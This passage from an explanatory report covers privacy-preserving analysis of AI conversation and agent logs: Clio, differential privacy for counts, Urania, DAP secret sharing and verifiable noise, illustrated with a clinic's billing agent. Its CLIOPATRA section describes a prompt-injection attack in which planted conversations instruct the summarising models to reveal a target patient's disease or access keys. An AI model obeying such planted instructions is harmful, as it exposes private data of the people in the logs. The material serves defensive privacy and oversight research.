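The supplier would see only results such as "refunds for duplicate charges, 212 sessions". Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024 prices. At that rate, the clinic's 1,024 daily records would cost about 50 cents.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. These are good results for ordinary use, but the people in those conversations weren't trying to defeat the system.

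### Studies of agent activity

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied the same tool to 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Claude. Of these actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude made these judgements and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate calls into sessions. With data like that, the clinic's supplier could count refunds and approvals but couldn't tell which approval belonged to which refund.

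Anthropic can link the calls in its own coding agent, Claude Code. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had let three outside research groups design their own studies. One of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations without access to the conversations.

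Mistakes are hard to catch in such studies because nobody reads the underlying text. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will always find one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's group because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The clinic can read its own records, so it should compare a random sample of sessions with their assigned clusters before releasing anything.

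### Extracting private details from the summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents the first attack on summaries of this kind. The attacker submits conversations that are similar enough to the target's to fall into the same cluster and that contain instructions to get the models to reveal the target's details in the description. A minimum cluster size does not protect the target, because the attacker supplies the other members of the cluster.

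They tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public conversations and 100 invented medical ones. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. Guessing from those facts alone succeeded 22% of the time. The attack succeeded 39% of the time when Claude models ran the pipeline and 81% when Qwen models did. A version that guessed only when a description revealed the disease made a guess for 17% of the patients with Claude, and every guess was right.

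With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell as the dataset grew, from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The final privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease. Annamalai and colleagues also extracted access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations, which is worrying for agent logs, where secrets often appear in several places.

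Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its own service. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's dates or questions, and enough of them would have to end up in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Staff also review the clusters before release. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't cover planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance.

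Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service with a huge number of users, but relying on it wouldn't protect the clinic. The clinic writes only about 31,000 records a month and would probably summarise all of them. Anyone who can email the billing agent can also plant text in its sessions.

One alternative is to avoid free-text descriptions. OpenAI's system, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. This makes it much harder to extract information with a planted instruction, but the system can't reveal a problem that has no category.

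### Adding noise to a count

Even a total can expose someone. Suppose the clinic reports 40 patients with flagged sessions in November, then erases one patient's data and republishes the total as 39. Anyone who knows who asked for the erasure now knows that the agent's session with that patient was flagged. Hiding small numbers doesn't always help. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation.

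Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn from such comparisons. It requires a random procedure M to satisfy this condition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) allows a very small chance that the limit fails, and it is zero in the example below.

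To publish the 40, the clinic adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise depends on how much one person can change the count:

scale = largest change by one person ÷ ε = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/2). This equals 5% when t = 2 × ln 20, or about 6, so the published figure lies between 34 and 46 in 95% of cases.

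Suppose the clinic publishes 43. That result is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true count is 40 as if it is 39. Someone who knew about every other patient and thought there was a 50% chance that the last one was in the count could therefore raise that estimate to at most 62%.

The calculation assumes that each patient counts only once. If the clinic counted sessions instead, and one patient could have up to three, it would need noise of scale 6 for the same protection.

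### Rare events and repeated reports

Noise of about 6 hardly matters in a total of 4,000 from a hundred clinics, but it can hide a single event, such as a clinic's agent sending a patient's file to a stranger. With noise of scale 2, an overseer trying to tell a true count of one from a true count of zero would be right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Differential privacy can't make one patient's presence hard to detect and also make an event that affected only that patient easy to detect.

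Minimum cluster sizes completely hide events that are too rare to meet them. For example, Anthropic's study of tool calls excluded tasks that only a few customers performed. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a pattern is absent.

Real counts can be very small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 analyzed conversations, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. If Anthropic had added noise of scale 2 to that count, the published number could easily have been anywhere from −1 to 11.

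Serious incidents therefore need a separate process. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The clinic could apply its refund rule to every record, send any violation to a named investigator, and use the noisy totals only for trends.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because their privacy parameters add up. If the clinic published a weekly count with ε = 0.5, a patient who could appear in every report would have a total ε of 26 after a year. The guarantee would then be worthless, because it would allow a given set of 52 reports to be nearly 200 billion times as likely with that patient's data as without it. If the true count stayed the same, anyone could average the 52 published figures and usually get within 0.8 of it.

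The usual solution is to fix a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε, and divide it among the reports. With a budget of 1 for the year:

| Reports | ε for each | Noise scale | 95% of figures lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Quarterly | 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| Monthly | 0.083 | 12 | 36 |
| Weekly | 0.019 | 52 | 156 |

Weekly reports of a count of about 40 would be too noisy to be useful. More refined accounting reduces the noise somewhat, but the clinic would still do better to report quarterly. It can reuse a published figure as often as it likes, since rounding or charting it reveals nothing more about the patients.

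### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google researchers, applies differential privacy to the whole summarising process. It adds noise when it forms clusters of conversations and again when it counts their members, and it drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions receives only the most frequent keywords, so an instruction planted in a conversation can't reach it.

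Anthropic hadn't published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that they wrote. The table shows how many of that version's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each ε value is the total for all the steps, including creating the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

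At the strictest setting, the number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even this setting gives weak protection compared with the clinic's count, because with ε = 5 one conversation can make a result 148 times as likely. The guarantee covers single conversations, so people with many conversations get less protection.

Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both systems' summaries scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when the judges rated them separately. The loss of topics seems more important for overseers, because a lost topic may be the unusual problem they are looking for.

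Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with much weaker privacy settings. With Claude models, 48% of the attack's confident answers were right at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise clearly helps, but the formal privacy guarantee is weak when ε is this large.

Urania has since been used on more than test data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google used it on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania, so developers have some choice.

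### Adding up reports that no single server can read

In the systems above, one organisation holds all the conversations and adds the noise at the end. But hundreds of clinics may not want to send their figures to one company. Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, lets two servers compute a total without either seeing any clinic's figure.

Each clinic splits its count into two random-looking shares that add up to the count. The servers calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, 101 in this small example:

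| | True count | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 3 | 57 | 47 |
| Clinic 2 | 0 | 20 | 81 |
| Clinic 3 | 5 | 88 | 18 |
| Sum, after division by 101 | 8 | 64 | 45 |

Server A receives only the number 57 from clinic 1, which could correspond to any count from 0 to 100. The servers publish their sums, 64 and 45, which add up to 109. Subtracting 101 gives the total, 8. Each clinic also sends a short proof that its hidden count is within an agreed range. This prevents a clinic from ruining the total by submitting 90, but it doesn't prevent a false count within the range, such as 0 instead of 3.

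*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how the clinics and servers exchange these messages. The protocol, known as DAP, supports counts, sums and histograms, among other calculations. It keeps individual figures private as long as at least one of the two servers is honest. An accurate total requires both to be honest, since server A could add 10 to its sum without anyone noticing.

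The total can still expose a clinic. If an attacker submits 99 false reports and a clinic submits the only real one, the attacker can subtract the false values from the total to find the clinic's figure. Geoghegan and colleagues call this a Sybil attack. They also warn about attackers who choose two overlapping batches and compare the totals. Authenticating the clinics makes false reports harder to submit, and differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn if some get through.

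DAP is still an IETF draft, and version 20 appeared on 21 October 2026. The working group originally planned to submit it for publication in December 2023. The group has reached consensus, but according to its status page, the text needs another revision and is waiting for a document it refers to. The method is already in use, though. *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) describes Divvi Up, a service that collects software usage statistics by splitting them between two servers.

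For the supplier, DAP would work well for counting events in fixed categories, such as how many refunds failed at each step. It can't discover new categories in free text, so each clinic would have to sort its sessions into categories before submitting the counts.

### Checking that a published total is true

An outsider who sees "43 patients with flagged sessions" has to trust the clinic's arithmetic, and the noise makes cheating easier. If the true count is 40, the clinic could publish 36 and blame the noise. Noise of −4 or lower occurs about 7% of the time, so 36 wouldn't look suspicious. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this "a perfect alibi" because the clinic can't reveal the noise to clear itself. *Trust but Verify* (2021), which concerns data from transport companies, likewise explains that the noise must stay secret because anyone who knew it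 could subtract it and recover the exact count.

The clinic and the insurer can solve this by choosing the noise together:

1. The clinic picks a secret random number, a, and puts a commitment to it in the month's first record.
2. After the clinic has lodged the month's last checkpoint, the insurer sends its own random number, b.
3. The clinic combines a and b, and a fixed formula turns the result into Laplace noise.
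4. The clinic publishes the noisy total with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed a, the insurer's b and every record under the signed roots.

The clinic can't choose noise that suits it because it commits to a before it knows b, and the insurer can't subtract the noise because it never learns a. The contract should allow only one attempt and, as with the refund proof, treat a missing total as a breach.

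The part of the proof that covers the records can reuse the refund rule's circuit, with the last step changed to count patients with at least one flag instead of checking for approvals. Like the refund proof, it takes the records and their flags as given.

Researchers have built several of these parts. Biswas and Cormode give a method for proving that a noisy count is correct and that its noise was generated honestly, and they consider the method practical. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) includes circuit code that generates noise from two random numbers, one from the person making the proof and one from the person checking it. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends the idea from counts to medians. Nobody appears to have connected any of this work to a signed log of agent actions. DAP doesn't provide that connection either, because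 its range check doesn't show that a clinic's count came from its log.

Until someone builds such a system, the clinic can use an auditor who is allowed to know the exact total. The auditor checks the total of 40 against the opened flags and the signed roots, watches the clinic draw the noise, and signs the published total of 43. The public has to trust the auditor, but the clinic can no longer choose the published number by itself.
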